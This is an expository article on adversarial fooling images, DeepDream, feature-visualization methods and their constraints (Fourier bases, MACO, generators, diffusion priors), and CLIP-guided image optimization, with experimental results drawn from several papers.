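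Many of the evolved images repeat one motif many times. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. Real photographs seldom contain this kind of repetition, such as many rows of remote-control buttons, so the researchers concluded that such networks tend to learn parts and textures rather than an object's overall structure.

### Why success without gradients matters

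Evolutionary search can find fooling images without using gradients, so these images cannot be just a by-product of back-propagation, as the checkerboard patterns from strided layers are. The classifier's score is wrong on these images, and any procedure that selects for a high score can find one.

Gradients still help a great deal, and the way an image is encoded matters much more without them. Nguyen and colleagues ran gradient ascent on AlexNet for 20 example classes, and the network's confidence quickly passed 99.99 percent. Random changes to individual pixels failed on most classes even after 20,000 generations.

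The indirect encoding also shows that fooling images need not be noise. It tends to produce regular shapes, and the PicBreeder images show that it can produce pictures that both people and AlexNet recognize. The search still produced mostly images that people could not name, so using an encoding that suppresses noise is not enough to make the results recognizable.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes the products of unconstrained searches as a collection of "hacks", including extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns and copies of common motifs without global structure. Many of the evolved images from the indirect encoding fit the last description.

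### Testing the images on other networks

Many fooling images get the same label from a second network, which suggests that they don't all exploit accidents of one network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 1,000 images for each, and gave each set to the other network. On average, the other network gave 64 percent of the images the same top label as the network they were evolved for, compared with about 0.1 percent expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

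The agreement was mostly at lower confidence, and both networks were more than 99 percent confident in the same label for only 6 percent of the images. When the labels matched, the original network was more confident in 97 percent of cases. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, gave the same label to about 19 percent of the images. The search thus seems to exploit some features that networks trained on the same photographs share and some that are specific to one network.

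The researchers also evolved images against the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, 231 classes had an image with at least 90 percent confidence, and the median was 65.2 percent. Two of the networks, AlexNet and CaffeNet, have almost the same design, so this was a milder test than one with three distinct designs.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

One possible remedy is to train a network on fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues added images evolved with the indirect encoding to the dataset as a new class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and then ran the evolutionary search again on that network.

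The experiment on handwritten digits started with 6,000 fooling images in the training set and added 1,000 more in each round. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell to 72.5 percent for the fourth network but was back at 99.15 percent for the fifteenth. By then, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

The result was different on ImageNet, where the researchers added 9,000 fooling images as class 1,001, about seven times the number in an ordinary class. The median confidence dropped from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, while the error rate on the original validation photographs stayed at 42.6 percent. They suspect the results differed because patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

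To find out what the new network had learned, the researchers gave it 70 recognizable images from PicBreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it had learned, at least in part, to detect the style of the encoding, whether or not a picture showed something recognizable. The researchers ran only one round of retraining on ImageNet, and the new search used the same encoding as the images in the added class. The drop to 11.7 percent is evidence of protection against that kind of search, but not against gradient ascent on pixels.

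### How DeepDream works

DeepDream uses the same ascent loop to exaggerate what a network detects in an existing picture. In *DeepDream*, the historian of science Arthur I. Miller dates the technique's invention to the early hours of 18 May 2015, when Alexander Mordvintsev, an engineer on Google's SafeSearch team in Zurich, woke up and started to code. His first test used the cat from a picture of a cat and a beagle. The program gave the cat extra eyes on its head and haunches, and dog-like features all over its body. He posted several images on an internal Google site, where they spread quickly among colleagues in California.

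Google published the *Inceptionism* post a month later. In July, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code in *DeepDream*, which let anyone supply a picture and choose the layer, number of steps and zoom. Erhan and colleagues had already kept the connections fixed and let the image change six years earlier, which Miller describes as the great idea behind DeepDream. DeepDream differed from their work in what it maximized and how it treated the image.

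The user chooses a layer instead of a class or a single unit. The score is half the squared norm of all the activations $a_k$ in that layer:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k a_k(x)^2, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_k a_k(x)\, \nabla_x a_k(x)$$

The second formula shows why the method exaggerates. A unit with an activation of 4 has four times as much weight in the gradient as one with an activation of 1, so whatever already activates the layer most tends to grow fastest. Mordvintsev and colleagues give the example of a cloud that looks a little like a bird. Each step makes it more bird-like, which raises the activation and strengthens the next step.

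With its standard settings, the notebook that Google released, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, works as follows:

1. Make four versions of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the one before, and start with the smallest.
2. Shift the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels in each direction, which the code calls jitter.
3. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer, and use the activations themselves as the gradient at that layer.
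4. Back-propagate to the pixels, rescale the gradient so that the average pixel value changes by 1.5 brightness levels out of 256, and add it to the image.
5. Undo the shift and clip any values outside the valid range.
6. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 5, enlarge the accumulated changes, add them to the next larger version of the photograph, and continue there.

The jitter is a form of augmentation, and the change of scale affects the size of the added objects. An eye drawn in the smallest version of the image ends up 2.7 times as wide as one drawn at full size. The forty steps can change the average pixel by up to about 60 levels, many times the limit for a typical adversarial example, so the changes are easy to see.

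Lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers add complex shapes or whole objects. The results also depend on the starting image. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. They also produced elaborate, structured scenes without a photograph, by starting from random noise, repeatedly applying the method to its own output, and zooming in a little each time.

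### Dumbbells with arms

The June post also covers the ordinary method, which starts from noise and optimizes the image toward a named class, such as banana. This did not work very well until Mordvintsev and colleagues constrained neighbouring pixels to be correlated. They show pictures for several classes but give no scores. Later work on feature visualization tested such constraints in more detail.

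Their search for dumbbells produced recognizable dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had not fully separated the object from the person lifting it, and guessed that its training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm. They do not report checking the photographs. The arms could instead have appeared because the search adds anything that raises the score, even if the network can recognize a dumbbell without an arm. One could check by erasing the arm and scoring the image again, as Nguyen and colleagues did with repeated motifs, or by running the network on photographs of dumbbells on a rack.

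Unreadable noise and dumbbells with arms are different failures. The noise shows that the score is badly wrong on images unlike any photograph, but a viewer learns almost nothing from it about how the network represents a dumbbell. The arms are recognizable and suggest that the network associates them with dumbbells, which someone could check and perhaps correct with different training photographs. A viewer would also identify the dumbbell correctly, so the picture does not meet the definition of a failed search.

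The remedies also differ. The arms appeared even though the search already required natural image statistics. A stronger version of that constraint might well leave the arms in, because arms are common in real photographs.

DeepDream's animals need more cautious interpretation than the arms, because the program amplifies weak activations by design, without a target class. A dog's face in a cloud shows that some units in the chosen layer respond to dog-like shapes, but not that the classifier would have labelled the original cloud a dog. Mordvintsev and colleagues also point out that the network was trained mostly on pictures of animals.

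### What selected pictures can prove

A single picture can prove that a fooling image exists, since anyone with the same network can check its confidence, but it cannot show how common such images are or how easily a search finds them. The medians and class counts are much better evidence of that. Nguyen and colleagues chose one large display of evolved images to show their diversity, and those images have a mean confidence of 99.12 percent. The median for the same kind of search was 11 points lower.

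Szegedy and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the adversarial examples they printed at random. The *Inceptionism* post shows four dumbbell pictures and does not explain how they were chosen. The pictures prove that the search can add arms, but not that it usually does. Selection can also make a method look better than it is, because a researcher who wants to show what a network has learned has an incentive to print the clearest results.

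## Feature visualization and the constraints that remove the noise

Feature visualization uses image optimization to find out what a part of a network responds to. The part can be a single unit, a channel (one filter applied at every position in the image) or the logit for a class. Images that look like noise don't help with this, so researchers have tried many constraints to make the images readable. The results also show what has to change before a frozen network's gradient leads to an image that people can recognize.

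### From no constraint to dataset search

*Feature Visualization* arranges the methods by how strongly they constrain the image. They range from unconstrained optimization to searching a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most, which involves no optimization. The methods in between, from weakest to strongest constraint, are high-frequency penalties, augmentations and learned models of natural images.

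The dataset photographs that most activate a unit look natural, but they don't separate what activates the unit from what merely tends to appear with it. A unit that responds to blue sky and one that responds to aeroplanes could share many top photographs. Optimization can distinguish the two units because it adds only what raises the activation, but without constraints it produces patterns that never occur in photographs.

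Penalties and augmentations change the quantity that the search maximizes. A change of basis changes only the path the search takes through the space of images. Other methods, such as generator networks, limit which images the search can reach.

### Penalties on fine detail

The simplest constraints target fine detail, where most of the noise is. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

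$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

The search then maximizes $s(x) - \lambda\,TV(x)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For one colour channel of 224 by 224 pixels, random values between 0 and 1 have a total variation of about 33,300. A sharp vertical edge from black to white, running the full height of the image, has only 224. The penalty therefore suppresses noise while allowing some clean outlines, but it also discourages fine textures such as fur and grass.

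Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect. Suppose each blur keeps 99 percent of a coarse pattern but only half of a fine one, and the gradient adds the same amount of both at every step. The coarse pattern will level off at 100 times that amount, and the fine one at only twice that amount. Olah and colleagues point out that blurring is equivalent to a penalty on each frequency, and that it suppresses real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which mainly averages neighbouring pixels with similar values, preserves edges somewhat better.

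These penalties are hard to tune. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) generated images of a cash machine from an adversarially trained network, using different values of $\lambda$. Small values left noise and large values caused blur, even though readable images are easier to get from this kind of network. The best value also varies widely between networks.

### Random transformations

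With augmentations, the search maximizes the average score over the random transformations $\tau$:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[s(\tau(x))\big]$$

Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel turns it into its negative. If a unit's response depends on which squares are light, the shift turns a gain into a loss, and the average across shifts is close to zero. A patch of colour 50 pixels wide hardly changes under the same shift. Olah and colleagues report that even small transformations are very effective, especially together with a penalty on high frequencies.

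### Searching in a different basis

The largest technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was to change the variables that the search optimizes. Any image is a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies, and the Fourier transform gives the coefficient of each wave. Because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, Olah and colleagues rescaled the coefficients so that all frequencies have equal energy, then optimized those instead of the pixels. They also measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training photographs and switched to colour variables that are uncorrelated.

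Write the image as $x = Wz$, where $z$ is the list of new variables and $W$ converts them to pixels. A gradient step on $z$ changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \eta \, W W^{\top} \nabla_x s(x)$$

Images and values of $z$ correspond one to one. If no small change to the pixels raises the score, no small change to $z$ does either, so every maximum stays where it was. But the factor $WW^{\top}$ changes the direction of the step, and so affects which maximum the search reaches.

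For example, suppose the gradient is 1 for a wave with one cycle across the image and 10 for a wave with 100 cycles. Ordinary ascent changes the fine wave ten times as much as the coarse one. If $W$ scales each wave by one over its frequency, the fine wave's step shrinks by a factor of 10,000, and the coarse wave changes 1,000 times as much as the fine one. If one peak consists of coarse shapes and another of fine noise, the two searches can start from the same image and end on different peaks.

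Most of the images in the article come from 2,560 steps in this basis. The optimizer was Adam, which adapts the step for each variable to the recent size of its gradient, with a learning rate of 0.05. Before each step, the program transformed the image as follows:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
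4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Olah and colleagues thought the results looked much better and developed faster than those from pixel space, though they warn that fair comparisons are difficult because each method has its own settings. They could not tell whether the new basis only speeds up the search or also helps it find better maxima. Ordinary ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests it was slow rather than stuck. But the new basis also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when they turned off all the other constraints. Both effects could occur in a search that stops after 2,560 steps, well before converging.

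### Fixing the strength of each frequency

The Fourier basis slows the growth of high-frequency patterns but does not prevent them, and on newer networks this is not enough. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) used the 2017 Fourier basis to maximize each of the 1,000 ImageNet logits of a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a set of small blocks. On average, the resulting images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The researchers did not see this excess in older networks such as LeNet and VGG, and they report that no number of augmentations made the method work on modern architectures.

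Their alternative, MACO, splits each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude $r$, the strength of the wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall. The magnitudes stay fixed at their average over ImageNet photographs, and the search changes only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

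Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the coefficients back into an image. The choice follows psychophysics experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognize objects. MACO halves the number of variables and runs for 256 steps. It augments the image with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value and a random crop that covers a quarter of the image on average.

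Fel and colleagues made 500 images with each method from three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. The classifiers assigned the target class to between 48 and 97 percent of the MACO images, compared with 20 to 64 percent of the images from the 2017 method. MACO did better in all 18 comparisons. These results are limited evidence that the images are readable, because many of the unrecognizable fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for one network also got the same label from a second.

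A further experiment removed the augmentations one at a time on FlexiViT, another vision transformer. Its results include the logit and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of images with photographs using the activations of a separate network. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

| Method | Augmentations | Logit | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | Noise and crop | 5.05 | 208.1 |
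| MACO | Noise only | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| MACO | None | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| 2017 Fourier method | Full set | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| 2017 Fourier method | None | 12.4 | 312.5 |

Optimized images that are more like photographs have much lower logits. Removing the augmentations more than doubles the logit for MACO and almost quadruples it for the 2017 method, but makes both methods' images less like photographs. The network still gives the highest logits to less natural images, and the constraints therefore work by keeping the search away from them.

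Fixing the magnitudes does not guarantee that the images lie in the space of natural images, although Fel and colleagues say it does. In their own table, MACO's images without augmentations are slightly further from photographs, by FID, than those of the unaugmented 2017 method, even though they have the average magnitudes of photographs. Natural magnitudes prevent an excess of fine detail but do not determine how the image is arranged. Randomizing a photograph's phases while keeping its magnitudes produces a cloudy texture with no objects.

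### Augmentations without a penalty

If augmentations remove enough of the noise, the search might not need a penalty. Ghiasi and colleagues built Plug-In Inversion on this idea and applied the same settings to dozens of networks. Its main new augmentation, ColorShift, multiplies each colour channel by a random factor between about 0.37 and 2.72 and subtracts a random offset between −1 and 1. The method averages the training error over up to 32 versions of the image, each randomly recoloured and shifted.

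The search also enlarges the image as it goes, over seven stages. It first optimizes a small patch for 400 steps, then enlarges the result, adds a border of fresh noise and continues. This places the main object near the centre and settles its overall shape before there is room for fine detail. Without the gradual enlargement, parts of the object can be scattered or cut off at the edges.

ColorShift helps even though it makes the colours less natural. Ghiasi and colleagues conjecture that a search with an image prior can sometimes reach a high score just by finding natural-looking colours and textures, and that constantly changing the colours makes it rely on shapes instead. In their cash machine experiment, ColorShift removed the trade-off between noise and blur, and the search worked even without the total variation penalty.

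The Plug-In Inversion paper compares its method with a search that penalizes total variation and extreme pixel values. Each method made one image per ImageNet class, and other networks then classified the images. For a vision transformer, the share classified as the target class was 77.0 percent with Plug-In Inversion and 35.2 percent with the penalties. For ResMLP, a network that uses neither convolutions nor attention, the shares were 49.2 and 51.3 percent. Plug-In Inversion can use the same settings on very different networks, but it doesn't improve this measure on all of them.

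### Generators and diffusion models as priors

Total variation and fixed magnitudes are rough descriptions of natural images. A learned prior replaces them with a model trained on photographs. *Feature Visualization* credits a 2016 paper by Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues with using the generator from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Such a generator $G$ turns a list of numbers called a latent code into an image, after training against a second network that tries to tell its images from photographs. With both $G$ and the judge frozen, the search looks for the latent code with the highest score:

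$$\max_z \; s(G(z))$$

The search can now reach only images that the generator can produce from some latent code, so a noise pattern that the generator cannot produce will not appear, however high its score.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein) used the image generator Stable Diffusion in the same way. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through a series of denoising steps, guided by an encoding of a text prompt. *DiG-IN* used a deterministic version of these steps, so the final image depends only on the starting noise and the encodings. It back-propagates the judge's score through all the steps to adjust the noise and the encodings, with a separate encoding for each step.

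DiG-IN compares its images with those from an earlier method, the feature attack, on a unit that seems to respond to sand and contributes to the class "fiddler crab". On one test photograph, the unit's activation was 2.24, and the classifier was 93 percent confident in "fiddler crab". DiG-IN enhanced the sandy background, which raised the activation to 5.74 and the confidence to 99 percent. The feature attack raised the activation to 9.76, but its image showed mostly artificial patterns and the confidence fell to zero. An image that activates a unit more strongly can therefore reveal less about how the unit contributes to the classifier's decisions.

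Work from 2026 uses diffusion models to sample images instead of searching for a single best one. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for the distribution closest to that of natural images, $p(x)$, among all those whose average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the activation. If $s$ is the log-probability of a class and $\beta$ is 1, this is Bayes' rule, with the $p(x)$ that ordinary gradient ascent leaves out.

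Searching for the most probable image can produce one that is unlike a typical sample from the same distribution, a problem that sampling avoids. For example, judged by compressed file size, a blank image is more probable than any photograph, yet a random sample of photographs contains hardly any blank ones. Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of activation maximization in general, and they count MACO and VITAL (Gorgun and colleagues, 2025) as examples of it.

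Their sampler, EnergyDPS, starts from noise. At each denoising step, it estimates the final image, computes the gradient of the activation on that estimate and moves the current image along it. The researchers tested it on DINOv3, a large vision model, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They matched the activations of the two methods as closely as they could, with averages over 100 random features of 16.51 for MACO and 16.20 for EnergyDPS. MACO scored 0.42 and EnergyDPS 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, and raters in a small study also favoured EnergyDPS. QualiCLIP is itself a learned model, but neither method optimized the images to raise its score.

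Moving the search into a latent space doesn't always remove the noise. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualized features inside Stable Diffusion by optimizing the compressed code it uses for images. When they started without a prior image, every search in their tuning runs collapsed into high-frequency noise, so they had to start from an image that the model generated while they amplified the chosen feature. The compressed code keeps the image's two-dimensional layout, so it can probably represent noise much more easily than a GAN's latent code.

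The choice of target mattered even with a good starting image. One raw channel reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use, and its images mixed eyes, paws and fur. Many features from a sparse autoencoder gave clearer images, such as human figures or strokes along one diagonal. The diagonal feature still reached 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4, so even a readable image can produce an activation far outside the usual range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged readability by eye.

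### Separating the judge from the prior

A strong prior makes the image easier to recognize, but it also makes it harder to tell what the frozen model responds to. If the search produces a detailed face, the model may respond to faces, or it may respond only to two dark spots above a horizontal line, which the generator completes as a face because it has learned that they usually appear as part of one. The image alone doesn't show which is true. *Feature Visualization* described this problem in 2017, and Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior can hide evidence that matters to the model but looks unnatural.

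One partial solution is to keep the prior fixed and change the unit being maximized. Augustin and colleagues visualized four units that all respond to some kind of water. Images made for one unit produced an average activation of 12.7 to 18.2 in that unit and at most 2.7 in each of the other three. This is good evidence that the units respond to different things. But each search started from a prompt based on objects in the photographs that most activated that unit, so some of the visible differences could come from the prompts.

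Checking the result on real photographs is more convincing. Augustin and colleagues searched for images on which a CLIP-based classifier and an ordinary ImageNet classifier disagreed. Several results showed stone arch bridges that the CLIP classifier labelled "steel arch bridge". They then found that it made the same error on real photographs, including 14 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts. The prior helped them find the error, but the real photographs prove that it comes from the CLIP classifier.

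### A predicted face response four times as strong

A third approach is to avoid learned priors. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) does this for a model that predicts brain activity. TRIBE v2 takes the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video network, and predicts the response a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the cortex. Bladon and Bent froze both models and optimized a still image to raise the predicted response in one brain region relative to the rest of the cortex.

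They used a Fourier basis with a mild penalty on its coefficients. The image was greyscale and only 64 by 64 pixels, enlarged to 256 by 256, so it could not contain the finest patterns. For the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds more to faces than to other objects, all five runs produced eyes, noses or other facial features. The best optimized image had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a drawing of one and about −0.02 for random noise.

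TRIBE v2 predicted a response to the optimized image about four times as large as its prediction for the photograph. This was the only photograph compared, and another face might have scored higher. Nobody showed the images to people in a scanner, so both responses are only predictions. The optimized image scored higher than this real example, which meets the first condition of a failed search. It is less clear whether it meets the second, because the image does contain parts of a face.

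The constraints determined how much the image looked like a face. With colour allowed, the predicted response was almost the same, at 0.343, but fine pink and teal texture covered the face. Activation was also a poor guide to readability across runs. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face they had produced, although it did not have the highest activation. They recommend choosing images by inspection, which makes sense for illustration but makes the search's usual results look better than they are.

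Results for the other regions were mixed. The images for a motion-sensitive area had radial streaks like those in a photograph of a moving scene, but the images for the area that responds to places had parallel lines that Bladon and Bent would not call buildings or landscapes.

### When the image differs from normal behaviour

A readable image that produces an extreme activation may still be a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks in which a unit's visualization is unrelated to its response to photographs.

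Their first method adds a small circuit to a trained classifier. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. A separate detector $E$ outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from a feature-visualization search. Two intermediate units and an output $A$ then compute, in effect,

$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

with a very large constant $k$. On a photograph, $B$ is zero and $A$ behaves like the feather unit. During a search, $C$ is zero, and the gradient of $A$ leads to a donut. A variation of the circuit made the visualization show the *Mona Lisa*. When the researchers altered every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

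Their second method needs no detector because optimized images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. They added units with a threshold high enough to keep them inactive on photographs but low enough for the optimization to cross. Once active, these units dominate the gradient and steer the optimization toward an image the researchers chose. Visualizing each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

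These networks were deliberately built, so they don't show that visualizations of ordinary networks are misleading in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an ordinary network, Inception-V1, using the 2017 method to make images for its classes. At each layer, they compared the activations these images produced with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The optimized images scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and their similarity rose only in the last third. An optimized "cat" and a photograph of a cat thus both activate the cat output, but largely through different activations in earlier layers.

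The mismatch continued beyond the earliest layers, where different colours and textures could explain it, into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The test covered one network and one method. A stronger prior would probably do better because its images are more like photographs, but that improvement would not show that the frozen network had contributed more to them.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that a better search could not remove. Even if someone knows which images give the highest and lowest activations, and both values, no method of predicting the activation for a new image can guarantee a smaller worst-case error for neural networks in general than always guessing halfway between the two values. Even simple functions can have the same extremes and differ elsewhere. For inputs between 0 and 1, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their maximum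 of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

The proof concerns guarantees when nothing else is known, so the images can still be useful. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses and checking those against photographs. *Feature Visualization* contains an example where this worked. A single optimized image suggested that one unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

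## Raising a CLIP score directly

CLIP lets people optimize an image toward any text, whereas an ImageNet classifier limits them to 1,000 classes. They can therefore ask for things that no class covers and that may never have been photographed, such as a blue dog or a castle held up by balloons. Because the target is the text's embedding, a list of numbers, a program can also add the embeddings of several texts or subtract the embedding of a text it should avoid.

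This freedom removes a weak safeguard, which is that every ImageNet class corresponds to something that appears in photographs. Salvatore and colleagues tried gibberish text, which has no correct picture, and their search still found images that passed the threshold.

### Attacks on CLIP

OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, and about a week later Fort reported in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that it was easy to attack. He used CLIP to match photographs from CIFAR-10 to the names of the dataset's ten classes, and it labelled 87.37 percent of the test photographs correctly without further training. He then adjusted a photograph along the gradient toward a wrong class. Fewer than 100 steps were typically enough to raise that class's probability above 90 percent, and the altered photograph still looked much like the original.

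The attacks also worked with labels the search had not used. An aeroplane altered to match "frog" also matched "toad", and one altered to match "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though the effect was much weaker with long descriptions like this one. Fort concluded that the altered image looks like the broad concept to the model, so the attack does not depend on a quirk of one label. A simpler explanation for much of this is that the text encoder gives related phrases similar embeddings, so an image embedding that moves toward "frog" will usually move toward "toad" too. The result would then be better evidence about the text encoder than about whether the image encoder had detected anything frog-like.

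Restricting the search to a generator's images can exclude noise, but it does not prevent such attacks. *FuseDream* describes a search in the latent space of BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. The search started from the latent code of a dog and maximized the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours.

### Generators, strokes and augmentations

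Despite these attacks, people soon used CLIP to make pictures. Ryan Murdock's program Big Sleep kept CLIP and the image generator BigGAN frozen and adjusted BigGAN's latent code to raise the CLIP score. BigGAN kept the images from turning into noise but also limited what they could show. *FuseDream*, which presents a competing method, reports that Big Sleep could not produce a clearly recognizable blue dog.

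VQGAN-CLIP, public since April 2021, used a more flexible generator. VQGAN represents an image as a grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and decodes the result into pixels. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that adjusts these vectors for 400 steps. Each step takes many random crops of the current image, applies random flips, distortions, colour changes and noise, and averages the CLIP error over the crops. Without constraints, the images tended to lack structure. The augmentations made them more coherent but often left patches of unwanted texture, which the researchers reduced with a penalty on the squared size of the vectors.

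Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well images matched their prompts, from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6 over twelve prompts, while three trained text-to-image systems averaged between 2.3 and 3.3. The other systems had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of five images for each of them but used the first image from their own. However, the researchers also chose the prompts, drawing on their experience with these models. Because the raters knew each prompt, the test was easier than asking them to name what an unlabelled image shows.

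Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, optimized drawings instead of photographs. Each drawing consists of a fixed number of curved strokes, and the search adjusts their control points, thickness, colour and transparency. Before each scoring step, the program makes several copies of the drawing and gives each a random change of perspective and a random crop. Their comparison, with 250 steps per method, separates the effect of the strokes from that of the augmentations:

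- Strokes with augmentations gave drawings that the researchers could recognize.
- Strokes without augmentations gave high scores, but the drawings were nonsense to people.
- Pixels with the same augmentations gave interesting textures but no coherent shapes or colours.

Neither constraint was enough alone. The strokes cannot easily form fine noise, but the search can still arrange them in a meaningless pattern that scores well. Frans and colleagues themselves judged the drawings, although they did not hand-pick the examples in this comparison, as they had elsewhere in the paper.

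*FuseDream* used BigGAN again and averaged the CLIP score over copies of the image with random changes in colour, position and size, or with a random part blanked out. In the example that had failed, maximizing this average quickly turned the dog into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount, but maximizing the plain score had not raised the average in the same way. To get a better starting point, *FuseDream* also generated 10,000 random latent codes, kept at most 15 of the best, and optimized a weighted combination of them. For scenes that BigGAN could not generate as a single image, such as an elephant on a roof, it generated a foreground and a background separately and optimized them to fit together.

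| Method | What the search adjusts | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | BigGAN's latent code | The generator |
| VQGAN-CLIP | VQGAN's grid of vectors | The generator, averaged random crops and a penalty on large vectors |
| CLIPDraw | Position, width and colour of strokes | A limited number of strokes and random views |
| FuseDream | A combination of BigGAN codes | The generator, a score averaged over augmentations and selected starting points |

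### Why a shift removes the gain

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, use an objective that covers most of these methods. With $V$ for the image encoder, $T$ for the text encoder, $p$ for the prompt and $A$ for a random augmentation, the search looks for

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[\cos\big(V(A(x)),\, T(p)\big)\Big] + R(x)$$

The regularizer $R$ subtracts penalties such as total variation. The program estimates the average from a few dozen random augmentations at each step. In methods that use a generator or strokes, $x$ is the image that the adjusted variables produce.

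Averaging over random shifts can remove most of the gain from a small change to an image, as the linear scorer from the discussion of small changes shows. The scorer has 150,528 weights, whose signs we assume are random. Moving every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 3.04. Shifting this pattern by one pixel removes nearly all of the gain, because its signs then match those of the weights only about half the time. The best single pattern of the same size for 1,024 equally likely shifts raises the average score by only about 0.08, one fortieth as much, because most of the weights cancel in the average.

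A larger shape, such as a dog's ear, loses much less when it moves a few pixels. Kazemi and colleagues call augmentations an image prior because an image that matches the prompt should still match it after a small shift or change of colour.

This prior doesn't rule out textures that repeat across the whole image, because they look nearly the same after a shift. That may be why the pixel search in the CLIPDraw comparison produced textures without shapes.

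### Optimizing pixels with CLIP

Kazemi and colleagues nevertheless obtained readable images by optimizing pixels directly. They started from random noise at 64 by 64 pixels, increased the resolution to 128 by 128 after 900 steps and to 224 by 224 after 1,800, and stopped after 3,400. They applied random rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts, rescaling, colour changes and noise, and penalized total variation and large pixel values. Plug-In Inversion, which some of the same researchers had developed for classifiers, also enlarges the image gradually.

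Many of their pictures combine ideas in ways that the training images probably never did, such as a panda working as a mad scientist. They also contain mistakes, as when the prompt "a big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. This fits earlier evidence that CLIP treats a sentence much like an unordered list of words. The image can still score well because the score hardly depends on which adjective belongs to which animal.

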